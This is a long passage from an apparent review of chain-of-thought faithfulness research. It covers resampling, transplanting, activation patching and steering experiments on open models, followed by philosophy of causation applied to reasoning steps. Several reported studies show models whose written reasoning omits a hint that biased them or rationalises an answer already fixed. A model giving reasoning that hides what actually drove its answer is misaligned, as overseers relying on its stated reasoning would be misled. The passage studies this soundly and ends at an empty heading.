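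Off-policy text can also distort results in the other direction, by giving the model something to respond to. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, neutral or adversarial insertions lengthened the chains by up to 250% in some settings. Much of the text after such an edit may be a response to the edit, which the model would not have written if it had taken another path on its own.

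Some designs combine the two approaches. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a step with a corrupted or incompatible one, then lets the model write everything after it. A step scores highly if corrupting it repeatedly turns a successful chain into a failed one. On ten questions, removing dispensable steps raised the average step score from 0.41 to 0.88. At least part of this increase is automatic, because dropping low-scoring steps raises the average.

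### Moving a chain to another prompt

Resampling can also show whether the text of a chain transmits an influence it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to the distilled Qwen model from *Thought Anchors*, with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

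They then took the first sentence of the chain, placed it under the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, it could affect the new continuations only through the sentences written under its influence.

Macar and colleagues found that the more of the chain they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence accounted for the whole effect, and the model did not immediately spot a flaw and backtrack, so the bias in each step was mild. Across all the chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, a real process in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

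This is strong evidence that the answers depended on the written steps, even though the steps omitted one of their causes. The gradual climb is harder to attribute to the hint, because the experimenters had selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. Any chain whose reasoning leads to B should make B more likely when a model continues from it. It would be useful to test whether the probability of B climbs as gradually in chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

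A related experiment on job applications shows that observing the text alone can mislead. A Qwen model had to decide whether to interview a candidate. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", it declined 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. By contrast, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the acceptance rate for one résumé by 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues think this sentence prompts the model to apply the standard for an interview, which is lower than the standard for a job offer.

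### Steps that raise the probability of the answer

The divergence measure does not indicate whether a sentence moves the model towards its final answer or away from it. It can also be large because probability moves between two wrong answers. For these reasons, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define importance more simply, borrowing the notion of advantage from reinforcement learning:

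```
advantage of a step = P(the chain's final answer, given the text up to and including the step)
                      − P(the chain's final answer, given the text before the step)
```

They estimated each probability from 50 continuations, using Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and questions from six sets of maths problems. In one chain on a geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. The earlier remark left the probability of its final answer unchanged. The later one uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. The later remark is more specific, but a reader could not tell from that alone that it was correct.

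With 50 continuations, chance can easily produce differences of ten percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore pooled the estimates from neighbouring steps and looked for points where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there. They call a step consequential if the change very probably exceeds ten points and they can attribute it to that step alone. On their main test data, only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps qualified with its thinking mode (a setting that makes it write a long chain before replying) turned off, and the proportion was lower with it on. But the method can mislead when the probability climbs gradually. When simulated climbs were spread evenly over five steps, it wrongly attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time.

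The prompt can also make the steps less consequential. On 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of the smallest model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included an expert's opinion, only 15% did, and the model nearly always agreed with the expert.

Du and colleagues also tracked how the probability of a *correct* answer changed over each response. With thinking on, the share of responses in which a correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Larger models showed a similar but smaller rise, from 25% to 39%. They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

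That conclusion goes too far. The probability at the first step comes from continuations in which the model still writes out its whole chain. If the model reliably solves a problem by working through it, the probability will be high from the start, even if it could not answer without the working. Forcing an answer at the first step would test whether the model had already solved the problem. The 61% shows that success was predictable, and it may be somewhat inflated because Du and colleagues left out the thinking model's longest responses, which probably came from harder problems.

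They also test whether another model can identify the consequential steps by reading. The judges saw the question, the correct answer and the full response. Even the best untrained judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Training helped with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in those responses, compared with only 8% to 16% in correct ones. Larger or newer judges might do better, but reading a step is a poor substitute for measuring its importance, including for the teacher who reads the television problem and credits the multiplication.

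### Cost, similarity and access

Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences, a single chain requires 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens at the lengths Bogdan and colleagues report. Chains written in thinking mode can have more than a thousand steps, so they require even more. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

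The measures that require a dissimilar replacement also depend on the threshold for dissimilarity. Bogdan and colleagues set it at the median, so about half of all pairs count as dissimilar, however alike the sentences are. Similarity of this kind is a rough guide to content. "24% of 30% is 7.2%" and "20% of 30% is 6%" share most of their words and may well count as similar, although they support different answers. If the model nearly always writes the same thing at a given point, few dissimilar replacements remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

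Finally, the experimenter needs to see the raw chain and restart the model in the middle of it. Outsiders cannot do this with most leading commercial models, so the findings above come from open models, many of them small.

### Several answers to one question

Even with unlimited computing and perfect access, the question "would the answer have differed without this step?" has no single answer. Suppose a model reaches the point in the television problem where it usually multiplies. It does so 90% of the time, and then answers D in 95% of cases. In the other 10%, it writes something else first. Half of those continuations return to the multiplication later, and 80% of them end in D. The other half never do the multiplication, and only 10% of them end in D. All of these figures are invented, and they give three different results:

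| What takes the place of the multiplication | Probability of D | Fall from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the model writes next, which may be the multiplication again | 90% | 5 points |
| Any other sentence at that point | 45% | 50 points |
| Any other sentence, with no multiplication later | 10% | 85 points |

The advantage measured by Du and colleagues corresponds to the fall of 5 points. The measure in *Thought Anchors* makes the comparison that gives 50 points, and the stricter one in *Thought Branches* makes the comparison that gives 85, although both express the difference as a divergence. Du and colleagues prove how the smaller two figures are related. If the model would have written the step anyway with probability π, then:

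```
fall with any other sentence = advantage / (1 − π)
```

Here that is 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50. The more predictable a step is, the more the two figures differ, and a step that the model was certain to write has an advantage of zero however much depends on it. Du and colleagues accept this and give the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a step can be logically necessary but have no advantage because a strong model would get the answer right from any point.

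The causal condition does not specify an alternative to the stated step, so anyone testing it has to choose one. Advantage identifies the steps at which an uncertain outcome became more or less likely, so it helps explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed. It is a poor test of whether the model inferred its answer from a step, because a step that the model always takes and always gets right scores zero, even if the answer depends on it.

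## Interventions inside the network: tracing a step's route to the answer

All the tests so far change the text and then look at the answer, so they can't show how the change affected the answer. Suppose an experimenter changes 7.2% to 6% in the television chain and the model stops answering D. The model may have used the false figure as its result, or it may have detected that the figure doesn't fit the earlier lines and become less certain of the whole chain. To distinguish these cases, researchers intervene on the values the network computes as it processes the text.

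### Copying values from one run into another

A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer updates the list. Through attention, a layer can also draw on the lists for earlier tokens, so by the middle layers the list for "24" may reflect what the 24% is a percentage of, as well as the figure itself.

Activation patching tests what a model's activations at one place contribute by replacing them with activations from another run. The experimenter runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect and saves the activations from the second. The experimenter then reruns the model on the first text, overwriting the activations for certain tokens at a certain layer with the saved ones. Because the text is unchanged, any difference in the output must come from the new activations. Brauer and colleagues used this method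 on rows of dots.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied it to steps that a model writes itself. Their prompts list facts about invented words, which the model cannot have memorised in training, and ask it to follow a series of two to six links. The model must write down the word it reaches at each step. An example in the same style, with words made up for illustration, asks for the rival of the owner of the guide of Tavo:

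| | Original run | Run with one fact altered | Original run, step 1 patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide of Tavo, according to the prompt | Blick | Grumm | Blick |
| Step 1 as written | Blick | Grumm | Blick |
| Activations at step 1 | From "Blick" | From "Grumm" | From "Grumm" |
| Step 2, the owner | Sorve | Vost | Vost, if the model uses step 1 |
| Answer, the rival | Penk | Lume | Lume, if the model uses steps 1 and 2 |

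The original prompt also gives Grumm's owner and Vost's rival, so the model can look up everything it needs to reach Lume. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count a patch as a success only if the model answers Lume, as predicted.

As in the corruption tests by Somov and colleagues, a switch to the predicted answer is stronger evidence than just any change in the answer, which could come from damage to the computation. The model is unlikely to answer Lume by accident, because reaching it takes two correct lookups starting from Grumm. When the model does answer Lume, the patch has passed on the content of the step, and the model has used that content.

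### How often the predicted answer came

In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, patching a step at layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 attempts. Inserting the same activations at a random position outside the steps produced it in 11.3%. Even that is more than one would expect from random disruption, probably because the copied values carry some information about Grumm wherever they are inserted. In up to 19% of cases, depending on the layer, patching a step changed the answer to something other than the predicted word, and a test that counted any change in the answer would have included these cases.

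To find the maximum rate, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model rewrite its whole chain, which gave the predicted answer in 83% of cases. They say that the steps carry about 96% of the achievable effect, although 76.9% is closer to 93% of 83%. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and had disappeared by layer 20 of 36. By that depth, the model has apparently already moved the needed information from the step to later tokens.

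They also ran an ordinary corruption test on the same problems. Editing the word in the written step gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. In a case-by-case comparison, 111 answers switched only under text editing and 14 only under patching, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, and that researchers should treat text-editing scores as upper bounds.

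This conclusion assumes that the patch captures all of the reliance, which is doubtful. A patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up "Blick" from those layers, whereas a text edit replaces the word at every layer. Some of the 11.4 points may therefore be reliance that the patch missed. The difference was also largest on the shortest problems, at 20.2 points for two links compared with 6.6 for six. The patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% throughout, so the gap must have narrowed because text edits worked less often on longer problems.

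In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, the rate of predicted switches was 54.8% overall and fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six, although text editing still gave rates 9 to 19 points higher. The written steps thus mattered less as the problems got harder. But the model produced a correct answer in the right format on only 120 of 250 problems, compared with 224 for the larger model, so its results for long problems may rest on few cases.

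This short preprint covers two small models from one family, on an artificial task that requires them to write out every intermediate word. The attempts also include the last step, one of two in a two-link problem, where the model only has to copy the word as its answer. The results are good evidence that a model can use its stated steps as a reader would assume, but they can't be generalized to mathematics or ordinary questions.

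### Measuring damage instead

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching without a predicted answer. They take activations from a run with no chain of thought, insert them at the chain's tokens in a run that has one, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. As a control, they do the same at randomly chosen tokens outside the chain. At each layer, the two drops give an index between 0 and 1:

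```
index = (drop from patching the chain − drop from patching elsewhere)
        / (drop from patching the chain + drop from patching elsewhere)
```

If patching the chain causes a drop of 0.6 and patching elsewhere causes a drop of 0.2, the index is 0.5. The index is zero if patching elsewhere causes as large a drop as patching the chain, or if both drops are tiny. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated intermediate facts, Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082 across its layers. The nearly four times larger phi-4 averaged only 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's training for reasoning. Their summary of results gives identical figures for two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

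Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000, although it followed 76.9% of the patches in the lookup task. The tasks differ, and a model may be able to answer many StrategyQA questions from memory. The index can also be zero when the chain matters a good deal, if the question's tokens matter as much. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that information from the chain may already have reached later tokens at a lower layer, in which case patching the chain at a higher layer has no effect. A score near zero therefore doesn't establish that the model bypassed its chain.

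Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also measure a loss of confidence, but despite the word "Mechanistic" in the title, their causal test edits the text rather than the network's internals. They put an error into one step, delete everything after it, and record the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer in the model's raw scores. They then calculate the percentage of this lead that is lost. A fall from 4 to 1 is a loss of 75%, and a rise from 4 to 6 is a loss of −50%.

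On school maths problems, two of the three models Ye and colleagues tested scored above 96. On logic puzzles about invented categories, Gemma 2 scored −52.5, meaning that corrupting the reasoning chain made it more confident in the right answer. With intact chains, it was 99% accurate on these puzzles. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had computed the answers in advance and that the chain was a distraction. But the test also deletes the rest of the chain, so the extra confidence may have come from having less text rather than from the false step.

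They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the chain, after which steps contribute little or do harm. In their detailed results, however, the most influential step falls anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through. For two models on the logic puzzles it was the last step, so no steps came after the horizon. Their internal measurements are only correlational. In one of them, on a bracket-matching task, a probe could read the nesting depth from Gemma's activations 82% of the time, yet Gemma got none of the answers right.

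Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, patch activations in the opposite direction, from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run without one. This made the correct answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Their chain-of-thought prompt was three worked examples followed by the question, and they took the activations from the end of that input. The result is therefore more about the influence of worked examples than the influence of steps the model wrote.

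### Making a model use or disregard a step

Zhao and colleagues, who devised the True-Thinking Score, looked for an internal difference between steps that a model uses and steps that it doesn't. They subtracted the average activations at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring steps, which gave them a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the activations at a step should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should make the model use it less. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

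In one test, they added the direction in cases where the model had answered correctly despite a false step, to see whether the answer became wrong. In another, they subtracted the direction in cases where a false step had misled the model, to see whether the answer became correct. The table compares the share of answers that flipped with the share for a random direction of the same size. The results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at whichever layer worked best.

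| Competition problems | Right to wrong: steered, random | Wrong to right: steered, random |
|---|---|---|
| AMC, the source of the direction | 55.0%, 4.0% | 55.7%, 26.9% |
| MATH | 49.8%, 2.0% | 69.2%, 30.2% |
| AIME | 55.5%, 1.5% | 53.6%, 21.4% |

The right-to-wrong results are more impressive because random directions hardly ever produced the same effect. Almost any disturbance at a false step can weaken its influence, which would explain why random directions often restored the right answer. Results were weaker for a Llama model, where steering made only 14% to 38% of right answers wrong. On the AMC problems, increasing the model's attention to the step worked better than steering.

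Zhao and colleagues also fall short of the lookup task's standard, because they counted any wrong answer as a sign that the model had used the false step, not only the particular wrong answer that the step implies. As supporting evidence, they found that attention at the steered tokens rose by an average of 193% when they added the direction and fell by 32% when they subtracted it. Steering also recovered up to about 51% of cases in which a model had written a correct self-check and then answered wrongly. They describe their result as an existence proof. If it holds, whether a model uses a step depends partly on the model's internal state, which a reader can't see from the step's wording.

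### Answers that are present before the chain begins

The probes in *Reasoning Theater* followed an answer through the chain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes to look for the answer at the last token before the chain starts, in five Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. The tasks had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Given one case that would end in "yes" and one that would end in "no", the probes correctly distinguished them more than 90% of the time on most tasks. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most, the figure was only 69% to 88%.

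Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction, towards the wrong answer. This flipped answers more often than equally strong steering in unrelated directions. In some of the steered chains, the model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In others, the premises stayed true, but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

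An invented premise suggests that the early answer shapes the chain, which then leads to the final answer. A conclusion that doesn't follow from the chain suggests a route around it. Cox and colleagues use these cases to argue that the effect doesn't depend on the written reasoning. But they applied the push at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so it may have acted directly on the choice of answer. They also had little success steering a model trained to reason.

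An answer that is present early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct chains with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they supplied a misleading chain instead, more than half of the answers flipped in every model on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though the models didn't need a chain for that task.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar early signs in small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. Their probes predicted the decision well before the first word of reasoning, became less reliable about 5% of the way through, and recovered by the end. The strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark"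 and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain often rationalises a decision already made, but one of their results complicates this. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards calling a tool flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model wrote a chain first, and only 29% when it didn't. A chain that merely commented on the decision should not have made it easier to flip. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the push acted on every token and a model that writes a chain produces many more tokens.

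### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that an intervention can change the mechanism it is supposed to reveal, an objection that affects most of these experiments. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in small steps. For 111 + 435, the chain is 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546.

When the researchers altered a digit in a step, the model's next output matched the altered figure only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered figure about half the time and otherwise gave the original. When it could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, so it had evidently detected the edit. The usual reading of such tests, however, would be that these steps had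 largely no effect on the output.

Kang and colleagues then patched one of the additions layer by layer. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the result follow the altered figure, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result unchanged. They suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, so a patch in the middle layers comes after that check.

To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other sums with unaltered chains and forced those patterns onto runs with an altered step. The altered figure then determined the result 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the model set its own attention. Patterns taken from other runs with an altered step gave 14.7%, so the increase didn't come just from holding attention fixed. The model seems to rely on this step normally, but to turn its attention elsewhere when the step looks wrong.

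Here, editing the text understated the model's dependence on a step, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane concluded that text edits overstate it. The tasks may explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B can easily tell that 111 + 400 is not 611, but a model has to go back to the list of facts to check an invented word. If the tasks do explain the difference, text edits are least reliable on easy problems where the model can recognise the error, and it is a mistake to call their scores upper bounds on dependence.

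The objection also applies to patching, because forcing an attention pattern is itself an intervention. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which patching activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In other cases, backup components took over from disrupted ones, which made an important component look unimportant. The lookup experiment therefore shows that Qwen3-4B *can* carry a step's content to its answer. It doesn't directly show that the model does so in an undisturbed run, though that is a reasonable inference.

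### From what would have happened to what did

Tests on the text show what the answer would have been if the text had been different. Internal evidence can also show which route the model took in the original run, because attention patterns and activations can be recorded without altering it. An intervention can then check whether the model uses the route they suggest.

In the television problem, a researcher could record where the model's attention goes as it gives its final answer. It might go to the 7.2%, to the letter D at the end of the chain, or to the percentages in the question. The researcher could then patch each place in turn, using a run with different percentages whose correct option is, say, B. If the answer changes to B only when the 7.2% is patched, and attention also went there in the original run, the answer probably came from the written result of the multiplication. This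 evidence comes closer to the causal condition than a changed answer alone does, because the condition concerns what produced the conclusion.

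## Where dependence and inference come apart

The causal condition requires the premises to produce the conclusion, whereas the experiments measure whether the conclusion would have been different without the premises. These usually go together, but a cause can produce an effect that would have happened anyway, and a belief can depend on another belief without being inferred from it. Both exceptions occur in ordinary life and have counterparts in chains of thought.

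### Lewis on causes that make a difference

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) built his account on the idea that a cause makes a difference to what happens. He counted the counterfactual "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" as true if some possible situation with both A and C is closer to what actually happened than any situation with A but without C. One actual event then depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

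What "closer" means affects whether an answer counts as depending on a step. When Lewis imagines that an event did not happen, he normally keeps the past as it was until just before the event. He rejects reasoning backwards from the event's absence to a different past. Suppose a model has written that 0.24 times 0.3 is 7.2%, and we ask what it would have answered without that line. Reasoning backwards, we could say that the model would have omitted the line only if the question had been different, and that a different question would have had a different answer. The answer would then depend on the line even if the question caused both and the line did nothing. The experimenters follow Lewis's rule when they hold the question fixed and change only the steps.

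Lewis stated this first account for a world without chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he later extended it so that an effect also depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. That version suits language models better, since their output is partly random.

Lewis held that dependence between actual events is sufficient but not necessary for causation. He defined a cause as an event connected to its effect by a chain in which each event depends on the one before, even if the last does not depend on the first.

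### Two steps that each settle the answer

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would have burned the whole forest, so it would still have burned if only one of them had been dropped. If a cause has to make a difference, neither match caused the fire. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

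A model can write a chain in which either of two calculations is enough to reach the answer. In the television problem, it might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and then work out the answer again by counting people. Of 1,000 Huhulians, 300 own a television, and 24% of those is 72, which is again 7.2%. If an experimenter deletes either calculation and keeps the other, the model still answers D. Each calculation looks like an idle step when tested alone, although the model may have used both.

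Deleting both calculations together would reveal the dependence, if the model has no other way to reach D. But the experimenter has to know which steps to delete together. A chain of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, has more than 10⁴³ combinations, so nobody can try them all.

Lewis called such cases "useless as test cases" because he had no firm opinions about them. His caution is reasonable for causation in general, but it is harder to stay neutral about inference. A mathematician who accepts a theorem because she has two independent proofs of it has surely inferred it from something. Wright's proposal implies that she inferred it from the premises of both proofs, since all of them are needed to fully explain why she accepts it. But she would still believe the theorem if she lost either proof.

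### A backup that stands by

In overdetermination, both causes act, whereas in pre-emption one acts and the other would have acted in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of pre-emption in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, but he would have shot the dictator if she had not. Although the first assassin killed the dictator, his death does not depend on her taking aim, because he would have died anyway.

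Lewis's chains handle this case. If the first assassin had not taken aim, there would have been no bullet halfway to the target. By the time the bullet is there, the second assassin has already decided not to fire, so without it the dictator would have lived. The death therefore depends on the bullet, and the bullet on the aim, but no such chain leads from the second assassin to the death.

Suppose someone asks a model how old Mozart was when he died. In its chain of thought, the model gives his dates of birth and death, January 1756 and December 1791, and subtracts to get 35. It then reads the 35 from the chain and answers. If the experimenter had cut the chain off at the start, the model would have recalled the same figure from training. A truncation test would correctly show that the model did not need the subtraction. But the subtraction did produce the answer in this example, so it would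 be wrong to conclude from the test that the answer came from elsewhere.

Whether Lewis's chains also handle the Mozart case depends on what happens inside the model. If a figure in the text stops recall from starting, the case resembles the assassins, and the answer will depend on some internal state. But recall may instead run alongside the reading of the written steps and finish later. Philosophers call this late pre-emption. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Lewis's chains fail here because the shattering doesn't depend on any event on Suzy's side. Even if her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have shattered the bottle.

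Lewis tried two repairs, and each suggests an experiment. The first was to compare the actual throw with an identical throw made when Billy is absent, so that the shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. Because the process from her hand to the bottle is the same in both cases, Lewis counted her throw as a cause in both. An experimenter could replace Mozart with an invented composer, whose dates the model cannot have memorised, and test whether the answer then depends on the subtraction. The comparison works only if the model treats the two composers alike, and it may not, because it can recall facts about Mozart but not about the invented composer.

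The second repair, from 2000, extends the account of causation to when and how events occur, as well as whether they do. One event influences another if changing when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second does. Lewis illustrated this with a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the major, who outranks the sergeant. They would still have advanced on the sergeant's order if the major had stayed silent, but if the major had shouted a different order, they would have followed that one instead.

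In this example, deleting the major's order would not affect the outcome, but altering it would. Similarly, a model might answer 35 when its subtraction is missing but 36 when the subtraction is altered to give 36. Corruption would then show dependence where truncation showed none. This may partly explain why false steps changed more answers than missing ones in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, though it would not prove that the original, correct steps had produced the original answers.

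Influence also has the drawback of counting too many things as causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced the fire, but most people would say that it delayed the fire rather than caused it.

### Frankfurt's standby device

Harry Frankfurt's cases, from *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), are closer to inference than the assassins and rocks because they concern reasons rather than causes in general. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to interfere unless he has to. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would step in and make sure that he decided for it. In later versions, Black has put a device in Jones's brain for this purpose. But Jones decides to do what Black wants for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing.

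Frankfurt used the case to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. It is just as useful here because Jones acted for his reasons, though he would have acted the same way without them.

The same case can be made for belief. Suppose a device is ready to make me believe that the streets are wet if I am about to conclude anything else. I recall that it rained last night and conclude that the streets are wet, so the device never switches on. It would be very strange to say that a device that played no part in my thinking kept me from inferring this. If that is right, dependence is not necessary for inference.

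A defender of necessity might reply that the device would have produced a different event. My concluding that the streets are wet *from the rain* depends on my belief about the rain, even if my believing that they are wet does not. Lewis considered this kind of reply in the case of Suzy and Billy, since a bottle broken by Billy would have broken slightly later. He did not want to apply it everywhere, because if a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the exact death that occurred depended on the victim's dinner, and dinner would count as a cause of death.

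The reply is more attractive for inference than for bottles, because the question about inference is how a person arrived at a belief. But it doesn't help an experimenter who records only the answer, since the letter D looks the same whether the model got it from the multiplication or from memory. To use the reply, the experimenter would also have to observe how the model reached the answer.

A capable model can reach the same answer in more than one way, and this ability plays the role of the backup device in Frankfurt's thought experiment. Models will normally have such a backup on easy questions, so the objection a philosopher could raise against Frankfurt's invented device, that it is too unrealistic to matter, doesn't apply to them.

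### Holding the other route fixed

Halpern and Pearl try to keep the link between causation and dependence with a more complicated test. The experimenter first holds the other route to the effect fixed, if necessary in a state it was not actually in, and then varies the suspected cause. Two variables are enough to illustrate this with the Mozart question: whether the subtraction is in the chain and whether the model can recall his age.

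| Subtraction in the chain | Recall available | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35 (the actual run) |
| No | Yes | 35 |
| Yes | No | 35 |
| No | No | Not 35 |

An ordinary test compares the top two rows and finds no difference in the answer. Halpern and Pearl would switch off recall and compare the bottom two rows, where the answer changes with the subtraction. In their terms, recall masks a latent dependence. On their definition, an event counts as a cause only if it and the effect both happened, the effect depends on it under some permitted change to the surroundings, and it contains nothing superfluous. The last condition stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as a cause of a fire.

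With only these two variables, however, recall counts as a cause by the same reasoning. The table treats the two routes alike, so it cannot distinguish a case where both acted from one where recall stood by. That takes a more detailed description:

```
reading   = subtraction is in the chain
fallback  = recall is available AND NOT reading
answer 35 = reading OR fallback
```

In the actual run, the model reads the figure and does not fall back on memory. If we keep the fallback off and remove the subtraction, the model no longer answers 35, so the subtraction was a cause. If we keep the reading on and remove the ability to recall, the model still answers 35, so recall was not a cause. Halpern and Pearl have a further rule that prevents us from making recall a cause by deleting the subtraction and letting recall take over. Under the permitted changes, the effect must remain while the suspected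 cause is present, even when other parts of that cause's route are restored to their actual values. Restoring the fallback to "off" removes the answer, so recall still does not count as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl conclude from such cases that, in general, to tell which of two candidates was the cause, the description must include something that would have been different if the other had been the cause. In court, this might be the side of the body where a bullet entered. In a language model, it would be a trace of the route taken to the answer, which patching experiments and attention patterns can provide but the text of the answer cannot.

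### What a contrived test can establish

Switching off a route creates a situation that never occurred. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a case that shows the problem. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it as a precaution, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause his survival, because there was no poison. But if the coffee had been poisoned, his survival would have depended on the antidote. On the earlier definitions, that makes the antidote a cause.

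A self-check at the end of a correct calculation is a similar case. The check might have corrected an error if there had been one. The sufficiency term of the True-Thinking Score comes from runs with corrupted earlier steps, so it may raise the check's score for a correction that the original calculation didn't need.

Halpern's remedy lets the experimenter hold other variables only at their actual values. The experimenter can then no longer imagine poison, so the antidote alone is no longer a cause. The new rule also changes the result for overdetermination. In the forest, neither match is a cause by itself, but each is part of the cause, which is the two together. This seems a sensible description of the two calculations in the television problem. Halpern adds that each match becomes a full cause again if the description includes how the fire came about, such as whether it took one match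 or both. He regards this as an advantage, since anyone who includes such details evidently cares about the mechanism.

Whether one event counts as a cause of another depends on which variables the investigator chooses. In one of Halpern's examples, a railway engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track. The two tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. If a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. If "took the left track" and "took the right track" are separate variables, the investigator can hold the first at "no" and suppose that the engineer had not flipped the switch. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. A chain of thought often contains a similar switch, such as "I'll use fractions instead of decimals" when either method would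 give 7.2%. Whether that sentence helped to cause the answer would depend on whether the experimenter represented the choice of method with one variable or two.

Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual accounts get switches wrong because of the same strategy they use to deal with overdetermination and pre-emption. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements about what caused a particular event are subjective, because they depend on the choice of model. One common suggestion is to consider only reasonably normal situations, which would rule out the train that takes neither track. It is unclear what "normal" would mean for a language model. An error in the working is abnormal for a strong model on school arithmetic but ordinary for a weak one on competition problems, so the same self-check could count as a bogus antidote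 in the first case and a working safeguard in the second.

There is also no agreed definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern and Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but dozens of papers try to improve on Pearl's account. Beckers's own analysis yields twelve distinct definitions, and Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. The repair therefore preserves the general idea that causes make a difference under some conditions, but a researcher who wants to know what one step did in one run still needs reasons for choosing those conditions.

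### Dependence that is not inference

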